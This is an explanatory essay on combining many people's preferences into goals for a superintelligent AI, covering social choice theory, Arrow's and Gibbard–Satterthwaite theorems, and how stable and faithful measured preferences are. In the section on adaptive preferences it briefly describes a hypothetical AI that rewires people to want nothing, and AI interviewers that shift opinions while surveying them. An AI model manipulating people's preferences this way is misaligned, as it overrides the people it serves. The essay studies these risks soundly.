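# Preference agglomeration: combining human preferences faithfully, at scale, to steer advanced AI

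## What is preference agglomeration, and why does advanced AI raise the question?

Preference agglomeration means combining the preferences of many people into one goal, or one set of constraints, that a powerful AI could follow. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), argued in April 2025 that there is currently "no faithful mechanism of human preference agglomeration that works at scale". If he is right, humanity as a whole has no way to decide what a superintelligent AI should aim at, and a much smaller group of people will decide instead.

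Ruthenis was answering Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who wrote the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI, artificial general intelligence, Kokotajlo meant an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expected that the first company to build one would keep it secret for some months. A few dozen people would then have to find out whether the system could be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and officials from the US executive branch would read the reports and make the decisions. Even if the technical side went well, that group could end up with more power than anyone has ever had. Kokotajlo thought there was a real alternative in which power never becomes that concentrated.

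In a reply under *Training AGI in Secret*, Ruthenis considers artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. He argues that if its developers can give it the goals they choose, those goals determine who holds power afterwards, so the people who pick them already hold all the power before the ASI exists. They might be kind and make the ASI loyal to humanity, or they might make it loyal to themselves and then be kind. Ruthenis treats the two cases as more or less the same, because everyone else depends on that kindness either way. The natural remedy would be to let everybody choose the goals, but he sees no mechanism for doing so.

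Ruthenis concluded that humanity as a whole cannot weigh in on an ASI's goals. He also concluded that nobody now in power is aligned with humanity in a way that would survive conditions as new as holding godlike power, because no existing person or institution is the product of a faithful mechanism. The second conclusion does not follow as stated. A president or a chief executive might happen to want what humanity wants, and might go on wanting it. But without a faithful mechanism, we have no good reason to believe this of any particular person, and that is a serious enough problem for the argument to stand. The argument also assumes that developers can set an ASI's goals. Another commenter doubted this, saying the goals might mostly form on their own, under the indirect influence of all the voices in the training data. Ruthenis saw only three ways forward, one of which was to stop building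 ASI.

### The vocabulary

Researchers usually call preference agglomeration "preference aggregation", as in the title of *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), and the two terms mean the same thing here. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) traces the subject to two French documents on voting, by Jean-Charles de Borda in 1781 and Nicolas de Condorcet in 1785, and credits the economist Kenneth Arrow with giving it an axiomatic basis. It is now a large part of social choice theory, which *Social choice theory* (List, 2013) describes as the study of collective decision processes and procedures.

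In this literature, a preference is a comparison in which a person prefers option A to option B. A ranking puts all the options in order and must be consistent, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A ranking doesn't show how strong these preferences are, but a utility function does. It assigns numbers to outcomes so that a higher number means more preferred, and the gaps between the numbers show how much more. Someone who gives A, B and C the values 10, 9 and 0 has the same ranking as someone who gives them 10, 1 and 0, but getting B instead of A would be a small loss for the first person and a large one for the second.

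An aggregation rule is a fixed procedure that takes individual preferences as input and returns a collective choice or ranking. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, give a standard formal version. Let $A$ be a finite set of options and let each of $n$ people have a preference ordering $\succ_i$ over it. The rule is a function $f$ that takes the whole list of orderings and returns at least one option:

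$$f(\succ_1, \succ_2, \ldots, \succ_n) \subseteq A$$

The definition doesn't specify which function to use, and the choice can change which option wins. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options, in which three well-known methods pick different winners from the same ballots. Borda's method, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second, gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Instant runoff eliminates C because only six voters put it first, and after their votes move to their next choices, A beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs elects B.

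In AI research, an alignment target is the goal, or the procedure for finding a goal, that an AI is meant to follow. Most alignment work describes such targets in terms of preferences. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), this is because "human values" is a notoriously imprecise phrase, and rational choice theory offered a way to make it precise enough for a machine, often under the name "reward" or "utility". Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, deliberately writes of "values" instead in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), because preferences may be too narrow to cover everything people care about.

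### Why ask everyone?

Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) collects reasons for developers to combine people's preferences rather than build in an ethical theory of their own choosing. The simplest is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2004 proposed that an ASI act on what humanity would want if it knew and understood more, wrote that the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Some developers may also prefer to leave ethics to society, and a large crowd may choose better than a few engineers would.

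Baum finds the last two weak. Claiming that the crowd chooses better requires a standard of "better", and taking that standard from the crowd would be circular. He objects to leaving ethics to society because society has many possible aggregate views rather than one. The result depends on whom the designers include and how they collect and combine people's views, and those decisions are themselves ethical.

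Conitzer and colleagues are more hopeful and expect input from a wider group to produce a fairer system, more accurate answers on matters of fact, and greater willingness to accept the result. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik side with Seth Baum (the two Baums are different people) and argue that aggregation moves the moral questions somewhere less visible. Both sides agree that someone must decide whom to ask and how to combine the answers. They disagree about how much two centuries of voting theory can help with those decisions.

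### From many people to one goal

Any process of this kind has to decide who counts, find out what they want, make the answers comparable, combine them, and act on the result. Seth Baum's 2020 paper names three of these decisions, which it calls standing (who counts), measurement and aggregation. Baum treats comparison as part of aggregation, but it is difficult enough to treat separately. Action is included because the purpose of combining the preferences is to guide what an AI does. Baum's running example, the driverless car, illustrates each stage.

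Suppose a self-driving car must choose between driving fast and driving efficiently. If it learns only from its occupants, it will tend to drive fast, and the other people affected by its pollution will have no say. Baum cites research in which energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed, a difference that adds up across the world's cars.

Suppose one occupant is an environmentalist who drives fast. The car could observe how she drives or ask her how she thinks she should drive. Both methods are technically easy, but they give opposite answers, and either answer has some claim to be her real view.

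The designers must next decide how to compare different people's preferences, such as how much cleaner air for a bystander makes up for ten minutes of a passenger's time. A rule that uses only rankings avoids this comparison but ignores how much anyone cares. A rule that uses strength of preference runs into trouble when people refuse to trade at all. If one person holds that excessive pollution is absolutely wrong and another that nobody may tell a driver how to drive, a machine that tried to measure the strength of both convictions could get infinite values on opposite sides. The designers can cap the numbers, but they would then misrepresent what both people believe.

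An aggregation rule has nothing to combine until this is done. Its output must then be turned into behaviour, such as a speed on a particular road in weather that no questionnaire mentioned.

Baum argues that a process can reconsider early decisions, such as who gets to vote, but how it does so depends on how somebody first set it up. Women in the United States, for example, first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. For the same reason, he argues, designers cannot "let the AI figure it out", because an AI that looks for society's view already needs some instruction about whose view to look for.

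### What "faithful" would have to mean

Ruthenis does not define "faithful". His usage offers two clues: he calls US voting systems unfaithful, and he allows that a small group might combine its members' preferences faithfully. The working definition used from here on is therefore not his, and no single author supplies it. A process is faithful if its result follows from what the people counted want, and if it meets five conditions:

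1. It records what people want, and adds nothing that the questioner put in.
2. It never overrides a preference that everyone shares.
3. It treats people alike.
4. Neither participants nor organisers can steer it by trickery.
5. People who understand it can accept the result even when they lose.

Recording preferences accurately takes more than careful survey work, because people's answers can depend on the method used to ask them. Baum's 2020 paper cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present. The estimated discount rates, the yearly rates at which future gains and losses shrink in value, ran from −6% to infinity. A negative rate means people care more about the future than about today, and an infinite rate means they don't care about the future at all. Part of the spread arose because some studies covered money and others health, but much of it seems to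 reflect the method of asking. An AI that took one of those estimates as humanity's view would be relying mostly on a researcher's choice of method.

Respect for unanimity is the mildest requirement on the list. In Arrow's version, if every individual prefers A to B, the collective ranking must put A above B. Among billions of people this will seldom decide a question, because someone almost always disagrees. Its purpose is to rule out any method that could give everybody something they all like less than an available alternative.

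Voting theorists also define equal treatment precisely. Their condition, called anonymity, requires that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots. Many respected institutions don't meet it. Markets give more weight to people with more money, and the US Senate gives every state two seats regardless of population. Conitzer and colleagues point out that AI developers might deliberately violate anonymity, for instance by giving experienced evaluators more weight, and they leave open whether democratic norms should apply to AI.

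The same paper gives a small example of how participants can manipulate the result. Three evaluators rate an AI's answer from 0 to 10. Two honestly give it a 6 and the third thinks it deserves a 3, so the average should be 5. By reporting 0, the third evaluator lowers the average to 4, closer to the 3 she wanted. If the system used the median, the middle value, her lie would change nothing, since the median is 6 either way. But in voting generally, every reasonable rule sometimes rewards a dishonest ballot, so the fourth condition can only be a matter of degree.

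Organisers can manipulate the process in more ways than voters can. Baum's 2024 paper describes how they could give standing only to allies, ask loaded questions, draw districts to suit themselves or, at the extreme, kill opponents. If a faction killed all its opponents, an AI told to follow the values of everyone currently alive would correctly report that society now agreed with the faction. Baum also notes that "manipulation" in his broad sense includes things people approve of, such as teaching ethics. Someone has to decide which influences count as trickery, and a vote cannot settle this because those influences shape the vote.

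A lottery shows why the condition about losers matters. We could draw one name at random from the whole human race and have the ASI do whatever that person wants. If the draw were honest, it would follow a real person's wishes, respect any unanimous preference, and give everyone the same chance, and nobody would gain by lying about what they want. But hardly anyone would accept it as a way of settling the future of the species. People put up with losing a vote partly because they can see that their side had some weight in the result, and in the lottery only one person's wishes have any.

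Kevin Baum and Slavkovik argue that choosing an aggregation procedure is a normative decision. Requiring it to meet any of these conditions is also a normative decision. For example, someone who thinks wise people's preferences should count for more will reject equal treatment.

### What "at scale" adds

"At scale" means that the process must work for millions or billions of people without losing accuracy, and for questions that nobody foresaw. Elections largely meet the first requirement. India collects hundreds of millions of ballots in a single general election, though each one records very little of what the voter thinks.

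The second demand underlies Ruthenis's remark about godlike power. He borrows the machine-learning term "out-of-distribution" for situations unlike those that shaped a system. Present-day techniques face this difficulty too. Conitzer and colleagues sketch a model that would predict how any person would rate an AI's answer, and they hope it would work as long as the person, the question and the possible answers resemble those it was trained on. An ASI would make decisions unlike anything in that training data.

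The organisers also cannot avoid this by asking about everything in advance. Thirty yes-or-no questions allow more than a billion combinations of answers, and a person's view on one question often depends on how the others turn out. The organisers must therefore infer what people would say about choices they have never considered, and those inferences must be faithful too.

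## Whose preferences count, and which of a person's preferences?

Most proposals for steering an AI by everyone's preferences refer to "humanity" without defining exactly who that includes. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and elections exclude them because adults doubt their judgment. Baum notes that leaving children out could also skew the result, since young people differ from their elders on some questions, such as the acceptance of gay and transgender people. A designer might also want to exclude people who wish others harm, much as some democracies bar convicted felons from voting. The designer would then have to define who those people are, and ideas about who counts as mad or unfit have changed greatly over the centuries.

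People who don't exist yet are a bigger problem because there may be so many of them. Earth will probably stay habitable for a few billion years. An AI that followed only living people's preferences could use up what later generations need, and since most people care less about the future than the present, they might let it. If future people count, somebody alive today has to speak for them. If each of them counts as much as one of us, these proxies would hold nearly all the votes, so whoever appointed them would in effect decide the outcome.

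Animals would need proxies too. We can watch a cow or scan its brain, but we would have to assume a lot to infer what it wants an AI to do. One reply is that animals need no representation, because many humans care about them and an AI that followed human preferences would take that into account. Adrià Moret, an independent researcher who wants an ASI's goals to include all sentient beings directly, compares this to an ASI that followed only men's considered wishes. Men might well wish women a good life, but few people would accept the arrangement, because women's interests would depend on how much men happened to care. Moret thinks animals and digital minds would be even worse off, given how humans treat livestock.

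*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three books on moral status, reports that all three describe it as likely, or at least possible, that many animals and artificial entities deserve much more consideration. Digital minds pose a particular problem because they can multiply. If a company could run ten billion copies of one AI and each copy had a vote, the copies would outnumber humanity. Baum is uncomfortable with both excluding and including AIs. Excluding them merely because they would win resembles apartheid South Africa, where a white minority disenfranchised the black majority, but including them could give them control of the process.

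The result of a vote on whose preferences count can depend on who takes part. Suppose a town of 100 adults and 60 teenagers must decide whether teenagers may vote. Forty adults and all the teenagers are in favour, and 60 adults are against. If only adults vote, the proposal fails by 60 to 40, and if everyone votes, it passes by 100 to 60. Either result would confirm the electorate that produced it, so the town has to choose an electorate before it can hold the vote. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. A vote could settle it only if every plausible electorate gave the same answer, and somebody would still have to decide which electorates were plausible. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) agrees with Baum that social choice seems unable to settle such questions.

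The working definition of "faithful" has the same gap. We can use it to judge how a process treats the people it counts, but not to decide whom the process should count.

### One driver, four preferences

Even if we counted only adults now alive, we would have to decide which of each person's preferences to record. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast, and some of the details here are invented. She says people should drive at 55 miles an hour, which is her stated preference. She drives at 75, which economists would call her revealed preference, the one her choices imply. Suppose she would settle on 65 if she knew that her speed saved six minutes a day and burned a quarter more fuel. That is her informed preference. She also wishes she didn't enjoy speed at all, which is a meta-preference, a preference about her own preferences. It doesn't specify a speed, but it suggests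 that a car choosing her speed for her should ignore some of her reasons for going fast.

Her statement might be for show, or she might only mean that other people should slow down. Her driving might reflect habit, or a job that punishes lateness. Many economists trust choices more than words because choices cost something. But choices need interpreting, and AI researchers usually do it by assuming that people are "noisily rational", meaning that they choose an option more often the more they like it:

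$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\, U(c))$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability that a person makes choice $c$, $U(c)$ is the utility she expects from it, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks what she prefers. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

Reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and $U$ leaves their product unchanged, and so every prediction stays the same. A driver who loves speed and chooses well behaves just like a driver who hates speed and reliably chooses what she likes least. The second driver is absurd, but her behaviour doesn't rule her out. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites work by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that a preference for simpler explanations doesn't rule her out either. The researcher has to assume something about how people make mistakes, and this assumption doesn't come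 from the driver. The first condition of faithfulness is that the process adds nothing of the questioner's own, so revealed preferences meet it no more easily than survey answers do.

Using her informed preferences seems to avoid her worst mistakes, but someone must decide which facts she should learn and how long she should think about them. Proposals for an ASI to act on extrapolated preferences extend this idea much further. Baum doubts that more reflection always gives better results. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum presumes that before Benatar studied the question, he did not want this.

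### How steady are the answers?

Even if a process counts only one kind of preference, people's answers can change with how it asks. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets with similar average payoffs, such as a near-certain chance of winning \$4 and a one-in-three chance of winning \$16. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher selling price on the riskier one. Choosing and pricing are both ordinary ways to find out what someone prefers, yet here they gave opposite rankings. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that this was an artefact of the experiments and tried to remove it, but in 1979 they reported that the reversals persisted.

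Wording can have the same effect. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked participants to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the programme with a certain outcome was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% of another group chose it when it was described as leading to 400 deaths.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people's moral judgments change over time. They asked people online which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants could complete up to ten sessions of 60 questions each over two weeks. The researchers repeated six pairs of patients in every session, swapping the patients between left and right and shuffling the order of their features to make the pairs harder to recognise. They intended three of these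 pairs to be easy and three to divide opinion. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, but many answered too few questions, so the results come from 19 and 52 people.

In one divisive pair from the larger study, an underweight patient had waited five years, had one elderly dependent and could expect ten more years of life from the transplant. An obese patient had waited three years, had no dependents and could expect twenty. Participants chose the underweight patient 53% of the time. On average, they made their own more frequent choice 86% of the time in this pair, compared with more than 99% in the easy pairs. Across both studies, Boerstler and colleagues report that participants changed their answers in divisive cases around 10–18% of the time. Some people always gave the same answer in these cases, while others split their answers evenly. Only 5 of the 52 participants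 were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. In the pair above, participants took about 14 seconds to give an answer that differed from their usual choice, compared with 9 seconds for one that matched it. The larger study also asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. People wavered most when their other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. These are small studies of one kind of decision, and because the layout changed between sessions, the figures mix the effects of order and time. But the size of the effect is not unusual. The same paper cites earlier research in which 8–20% of participants switched sides on whether to sacrifice some people to save others.

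Random errors may not matter much when we combine many people's answers. Suppose 60% of a large population prefer A to B, and everyone gives the wrong answer 14% of the time. A poll would then show $0.6 \times 0.86 + 0.4 \times 0.14 \approx 57\%$ for A, and A would still win. But wording pushes everyone in the same direction, so asking more people doesn't help. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, a change in wording turned a large majority into a small minority, and when the effect is that large, whoever writes the question can choose the result.

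Random errors also do more damage when an AI has to predict answers to questions nobody asked. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each participant's answers in each session and found that models from different sessions made significantly different predictions. They suggest that people may change how they decide from one day to the next. An AI that learned a person's views about kidneys on Tuesday might therefore predict different answers to new questions than one that learned them on Thursday.

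### Wanting what one can get

A preference can also be steady and still be suspect. A woman whose community never let girls attend school may tell every interviewer that she doesn't want an education. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has come to want only what she can get. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum used the idea to argue that we can't measure how well people's lives are going just by asking whether they have what they want. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) raises the same problem for AI systems that learn from people's choices.

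More information may not help, since the woman might know exactly what schools offer. But we can't discard every adapted preference either. Someone who loses the use of her legs and comes to love chess more than hiking has adapted too, and few people would call her love of chess false. To tell the two cases apart, we need a view about which circumstances were unjust or which adjustments were healthy. People disagree about this, so an organiser who corrects for adaptation has to take a side.

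The problem is wider for an ASI because it would change what people can get. Most of us plan for a job and eighty-odd years of life partly because we have never had another option. If an ASI could remove such limits, many of the preferences it collected beforehand would be adapted to conditions it was about to end.

Changing people's preferences might also be easier for an AI than satisfying them. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine a machine whose goal is to satisfy as many human desires as possible. Because human desires are incoherent and conflict with one another, the machine might best achieve its goal by rewiring people to want nothing more than to lie quietly on the ground. AI interviewers that shift people's opinions while asking about them would be a much milder case of the same problem.

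### Combining one person's preferences

Stuart Armstrong has tried to turn one person's contradictory preferences into a single utility function. He starts with the mental models people use when they think about what might happen. If Mrs X walks past a restaurant and thinks she would like some sushi, that counts as a basic preference. So does the thought Mr Y would have had if he had walked past. Any judgment that one outcome is better than another, or that some action was a mistake, also counts if it arises in a "reasonable" situation. Armstrong excludes judgments from other situations because drugs, brain surgery or enough persuasion could get a person to endorse nearly anything.

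The AI then gives each basic preference a weight according to how strongly the person holds it. For preferences about the world, Armstrong's default is to add the weighted scores:

$$U = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \cdots + w_ku_k$$

Here the $u$'s are different preferences of the same person. But for preferences about what kind of person to be, he uses a softened version of the minimum, because people don't want to lose one part of their identity in exchange for more of another. Suppose someone wants to be both honest and kind. One life scores 9 for honesty and 1 for kindness, and another scores 4 for each. With equal weights, addition favours the first life, 10 to 8, but the minimum favours the second, 4 to 1.

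Meta-preferences are applied last. They can raise or lower the weight of other preferences, and strong ones can change how preferences are combined. Our driver's wish not to enjoy speed would reduce the weight given to her enjoyment, perhaps to zero.

Armstrong wants the process to end in a utility function because he thinks it would be stable. An AI with inconsistent goals may drift towards consistent ones, and he would rather start from an adequate set of goals than rely on the drift to produce one. He aims only for an adequate result, since he doesn't believe there is an optimal one, and he admits that some of his choices are arbitrary. He compares setting the defaults to giving an AI a racing car with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, and letting it finish the design.

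The method has to assume a great deal. Someone must draw the line between reasonable and unreasonable situations, which determines what counts as learning and what counts as manipulation. The AI also has to find a person's mental models within its own, possibly very alien, model of the world. Without them, an AI that predicts behaviour well might still infer that people want to emit carbon dioxide, since they do so with every breath. Some people have terrible meta-preferences, or confident ones based on ignorance. In those cases Armstrong would give more weight to their ordinary preferences, but this means overruling what they say about how to interpret their preferences. If a person wants to work out her values by doing philosophy, an AI that respects her wish must either do philosophy well or simulate her doing it.

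Armstrong's problem is already one of aggregation. The AI must decide how much the driver's love of speed and her concern for the climate each count, roughly as if they were two voters. It can at least ask her how to weigh them, but when it weighs different people's preferences against each other, there is no equivalent person to ask.

### Should preferences be the target at all?

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong starting point, because a preference for one option over another leaves out the person's reasons. Two patients might both prefer a human doctor to an AI, one because she thinks the AI makes more mistakes and the other because he wants company. If the AI becomes more accurate, only the first patient will change her mind. An ASI needs to know people's reasons to handle questions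 nobody foresaw. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a person as first judging the options by separate values such as honesty or health, then weighing these against each other where she can, and then deciding.

Sometimes she can't weigh them. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security and no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without being indifferent. If she were indifferent, an extra \$100 for moving should make her prefer to move, and it probably wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this, because it has to give one option a higher number or both the same number, and if the numbers are the same, any improvement to one option makes it the better one. Li cites two experiments in which roughly half the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models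 of rational preference, so such gaps in preference may well be common.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have AI systems follow norms suited to their roles and negotiated by the people affected. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A good assistant should admit when it doesn't know what its user values, refuse to harm others, and leave a choice like the migrant's to the migrant. They argue that current training already works somewhat like this, since raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than which one they would personally enjoy. They also expect people to agree on norms far more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. When people can't agree, each can often use a separate AI, as long as it does little harm to anyone else.

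A preferentist, someone who wants to keep preferences as the target, can accept much of this. People have preferences about honesty, freedom and how an AI should behave, as well as about food, and a careful process could record their reasons too. Muehlhauser and Helm knew that human preferences were incoherent, so they recommended theories based on what people would want under better conditions. A preferentist can also point out that an AI with power over shared resources can't leave every hard choice to individuals. For example, an AI deciding whether to dam a valley will either build the dam or not, even if no one can rank the two options.

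The preferentist's best point is that people disagree about norms as well as outcomes, so someone still has to decide who takes part in the negotiation and what happens when they can't agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for norms that people *would* agree on, but an AI needs to know what each person would accept to predict such an agreement, and that looks a lot like a preference.

I think Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have the stronger argument about AI systems with limited jobs, because most people already accept standards for those jobs. Governing the world has no such widely accepted standards. They would rather people build many systems under many sets of norms than a single AI to govern the world, so their case is more persuasive as a reason not to build Ruthenis's ASI than as a way to choose its goals. If someone builds it anyway, the people affected will disagree about how to rank the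 norms, and the designers will need a rule for combining their rankings.

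## Is there a fair rule for combining many rankings into one?

Suppose three equal groups of people must agree on what an ASI should do. In future A it transforms the world as fast as it can, in future B it makes a few careful improvements, and in future C it leaves nearly everything alone. Each group takes its name from the future it likes best:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
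|---|---|---|---|
| A group | A | B | C |
| B group | B | C | A |
| C group | C | A | B |

The C group would like the ASI to leave the world alone, but thinks that if things must change, they shouldn't change by halves.

Majority voting can't always combine people's rankings into one. Suppose a third of voters rank three options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and it is now called a Condorcet cycle.

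When there is a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result. If the organisers put A against B and then the winner against C, A beats B but loses to C, so C wins. If they start with B against C, B wins that round but loses to A. If they start with C against A, C wins that round but loses to B. The future left out of the first round always wins, so an organiser who wants B to win can leave B out of that round.

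Voters can also look ahead. If A meets B first, the A group can see that honest voting will end in C, its last choice. So its members vote for B in the first round, B goes on to beat C, and the A group gets its second choice. But an organiser who expects voters to look ahead can still control the result. If the organiser wants C, the first round can be B against C. The B group knows that B would go on to lose to A, so it votes for C, which then beats A.

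Some rules can break a cycle. Conitzer and colleagues compared three voting methods on a set of 23 ballots that contains one. Ranked pairs resolves it by ignoring the narrowest majority, A's 12 to 11 win over B. But in our cycle of three futures, all the majorities are the same size. As far as the rankings go, the futures differ only in their labels, so any rule that treats all people alike and all futures alike must declare a tie.

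### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet all five of the following conditions. The rule must work for every possible set of individual rankings. Its result must also be a ranking, which may contain ties but not cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must agree. There must be no dictator, meaning a person whose every preference becomes the collective preference whatever the others want. Finally, the collective order of two options may depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

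The three groups show how the conditions conflict. Suppose a rule declares their cycle a three-way tie. By independence, A and B must then tie whenever the A and C groups prefer A and the B group prefers B, whatever anyone thinks of C. Similarly, B and C must tie whenever the A and B groups prefer B and the C group prefers C. Now suppose the B group changes its ranking to B, A, C and the C group changes its ranking to A, C, B. No group has changed its preference between A and B or between B and C, so both pairs still tie. A must therefore tie with C, even though everyone now prefers A to C.

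The rule could avoid this by favouring one group when it breaks the tie. Arrow's theorem shows that such favouritism can't stay small. *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Geanakoplos, 2005) gives an argument that begins with everyone ranking B last, so by unanimity B is also last in the collective ranking. People then move B from the bottom of their ballots to the top, one person at a time, until everyone ranks B first and B must also be first in the collective ranking.

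B can't stop in the middle of the combined ranking. If it did, there would be some option A at or above its level and some option C at or below it. Everyone could then move C above A without changing how they compare either one with B, because B is at the top or bottom of every ballot. By independence, the combined ranking would still place A at least level with B, and B at least level with C, so it would place A at least level with C. But everyone would now prefer C to A, which contradicts unanimity. So B must jump from last to first when one particular person, whom we'll call Petra, moves it on her ballot.

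Now let Petra rank A above B and B above C. Those who moved B earlier than she did still rank it first, and the rest still rank it last. Everyone compares A with B as they did just before Petra's move, when B was last in the combined ranking, so A is above B in the combined ranking. Everyone compares B with C as they did just after her move, when B was first in the combined ranking, so B is above C. A must therefore be above C, even if everyone except Petra prefers C to A. Repeating the argument with a different starting option shows that Petra also decides the order of pairs that include B.

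Arrow's theorem bears on two conditions of faithfulness, respect for unanimity and equal treatment. His ban on dictators is much weaker than equal treatment. Mishra (2023) points out in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that two people could share all the power without breaking that ban. But faithfulness doesn't require independence, so a process can give it up. Conitzer and colleagues likewise conclude from the literature that followed Arrow that, when people submit only rankings, a rule can avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes only if other options can affect how it orders a pair.

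There is some reason to let the collective order of two options depend on how voters rank a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the 2000 US presidential election as an example. Under independence, the collective order of Bush and Gore can't depend on how voters ranked Ralph Nader, even though he was on the ballot. But if a voter ranks Nader between them, we may learn something about how far apart she thinks they are. Borda's points use this information. They also satisfy a weaker form of independence, described in the textbook chapter *Aggregation*, which lets the collective order of two options depend on how many others each voter ranks between them.

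### Richer ballots and narrower disagreements

People could also grade the futures instead of ranking them. Suppose the groups give these grades:

| Group | Future A | Future B | Future C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group | excellent | good | terrible |
| B group | poor | excellent | acceptable |
| C group | acceptable | terrible | excellent |

The rankings are the same as before, but B now wins because its middle grade is "good", while A and C each have a middle grade of "acceptable". With an odd number of voters, ordering options by their middle grade meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. Late in life, Arrow acknowledged that grading lay outside his theorem. But the method depends on people meaning roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards may differ in any way, the grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a result much like Arrow's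 applies. Numbers have the same limitation, since Sen showed that measuring how strongly each person feels doesn't escape the impossibility unless we can also compare that strength between people.

Majority voting can also produce a ranking if people disagree in a more limited way. Suppose everyone agrees that the futures lie on a line from least change to most, in the order C, B, A, and each person likes a future less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. The A and B groups already fit this pattern, but the C group doesn't, because it prefers A, at the far end of the line, to B, in the middle. If it ranked the futures C, B, A instead, B would beat both of the others by two to one. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting on single-peaked preferences always gives a ranking with the median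 voter's favourite at the top.

Morreau (2025) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no ordering of the futures makes all three original groups' rankings single-peaked. If the rankings were single-peaked, the middle future couldn't be any group's last choice, but here each future is some group's last choice.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026), which is about ranking AI models by their benchmark results, lists other patterns of disagreement that avoid cycles. People's preferences may fit one of these patterns on some questions, and discussion may bring them closer. But arranging the options along a line requires the same line to fit everyone. People who agree that the question is how much an ASI should change may also disagree about who should benefit and who should be in charge, and their views on those questions needn't follow the same line.

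### Can a rule make honesty the best policy?

The A group gained by voting against its favourite in a contest with two rounds, but voters can also gain this way in a single round. If each group is treated as one voter, this is possible under any rule that always names one winner and elects a future if two of the three voters put it first. Whichever future wins, one voter ranks it last. She can move her second choice to the top of her ballot, and it will win because another voter already puts it first. If A wins, for example, the B voter can put C first and get C.

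Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that every significant voting system without an element of chance sometimes rewards a false ballot, and Mark Satterthwaite published a similar result in 1975. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that name exactly one winner without using chance, work for every possible set of rankings, and allow at least three options to win. Under any such rule, someone can sometimes get a result she prefers by submitting a false ranking, unless the rule is a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite among the possible winners always wins.

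Electowiki's *Gibbard's theorem* notes that this can be proved from Arrow's theorem. The proof starts with a rule that never rewards lying and uses it to build a collective ranking. A ranks above B if A wins when we move both to the top of every ballot and keep each person's order between them.

The answer can't depend on how people rank C. Suppose it did, so that A wins with one set of ballots and B wins with another, although everyone orders A and B the same way in both. Now suppose we replace the old ballots with the new ones, one person at a time. At some point, one person's change turns a win for A into a win for B. If she prefers B, she would gain by submitting the new ballot when the old one was honest, and if she prefers A, she would gain by submitting the old ballot when the new one was honest. Either way she can gain by lying, so a rule under which nobody can gain by lying must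 satisfy independence. Similar arguments show that the ranking respects unanimity and contains no cycles, and Arrow's theorem then implies that there is a dictator.

The theorem concerns the condition that nobody can steer the process by trickery, but it doesn't show that lying successfully is easy. A voter usually has to know how others will vote, and those others may respond with false ballots of their own. The theorem also covers honest-looking behaviour that few people would condemn, since *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses "manipulation" as a technical term for strategically misreporting one's preferences. Borda reportedly told critics that his method was meant for honest people.

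Single-peaked preferences also help here, because if the rule picks the median voter's favourite, a voter who misstates her own favourite can only leave the result unchanged or move it further from what she wants. For the same reason, the dishonest evaluator in Conitzer and colleagues' example couldn't pull the median rating toward the one they wanted. Switching from rankings to grades doesn't help in general, because Gibbard's proof also covers graded ballots.

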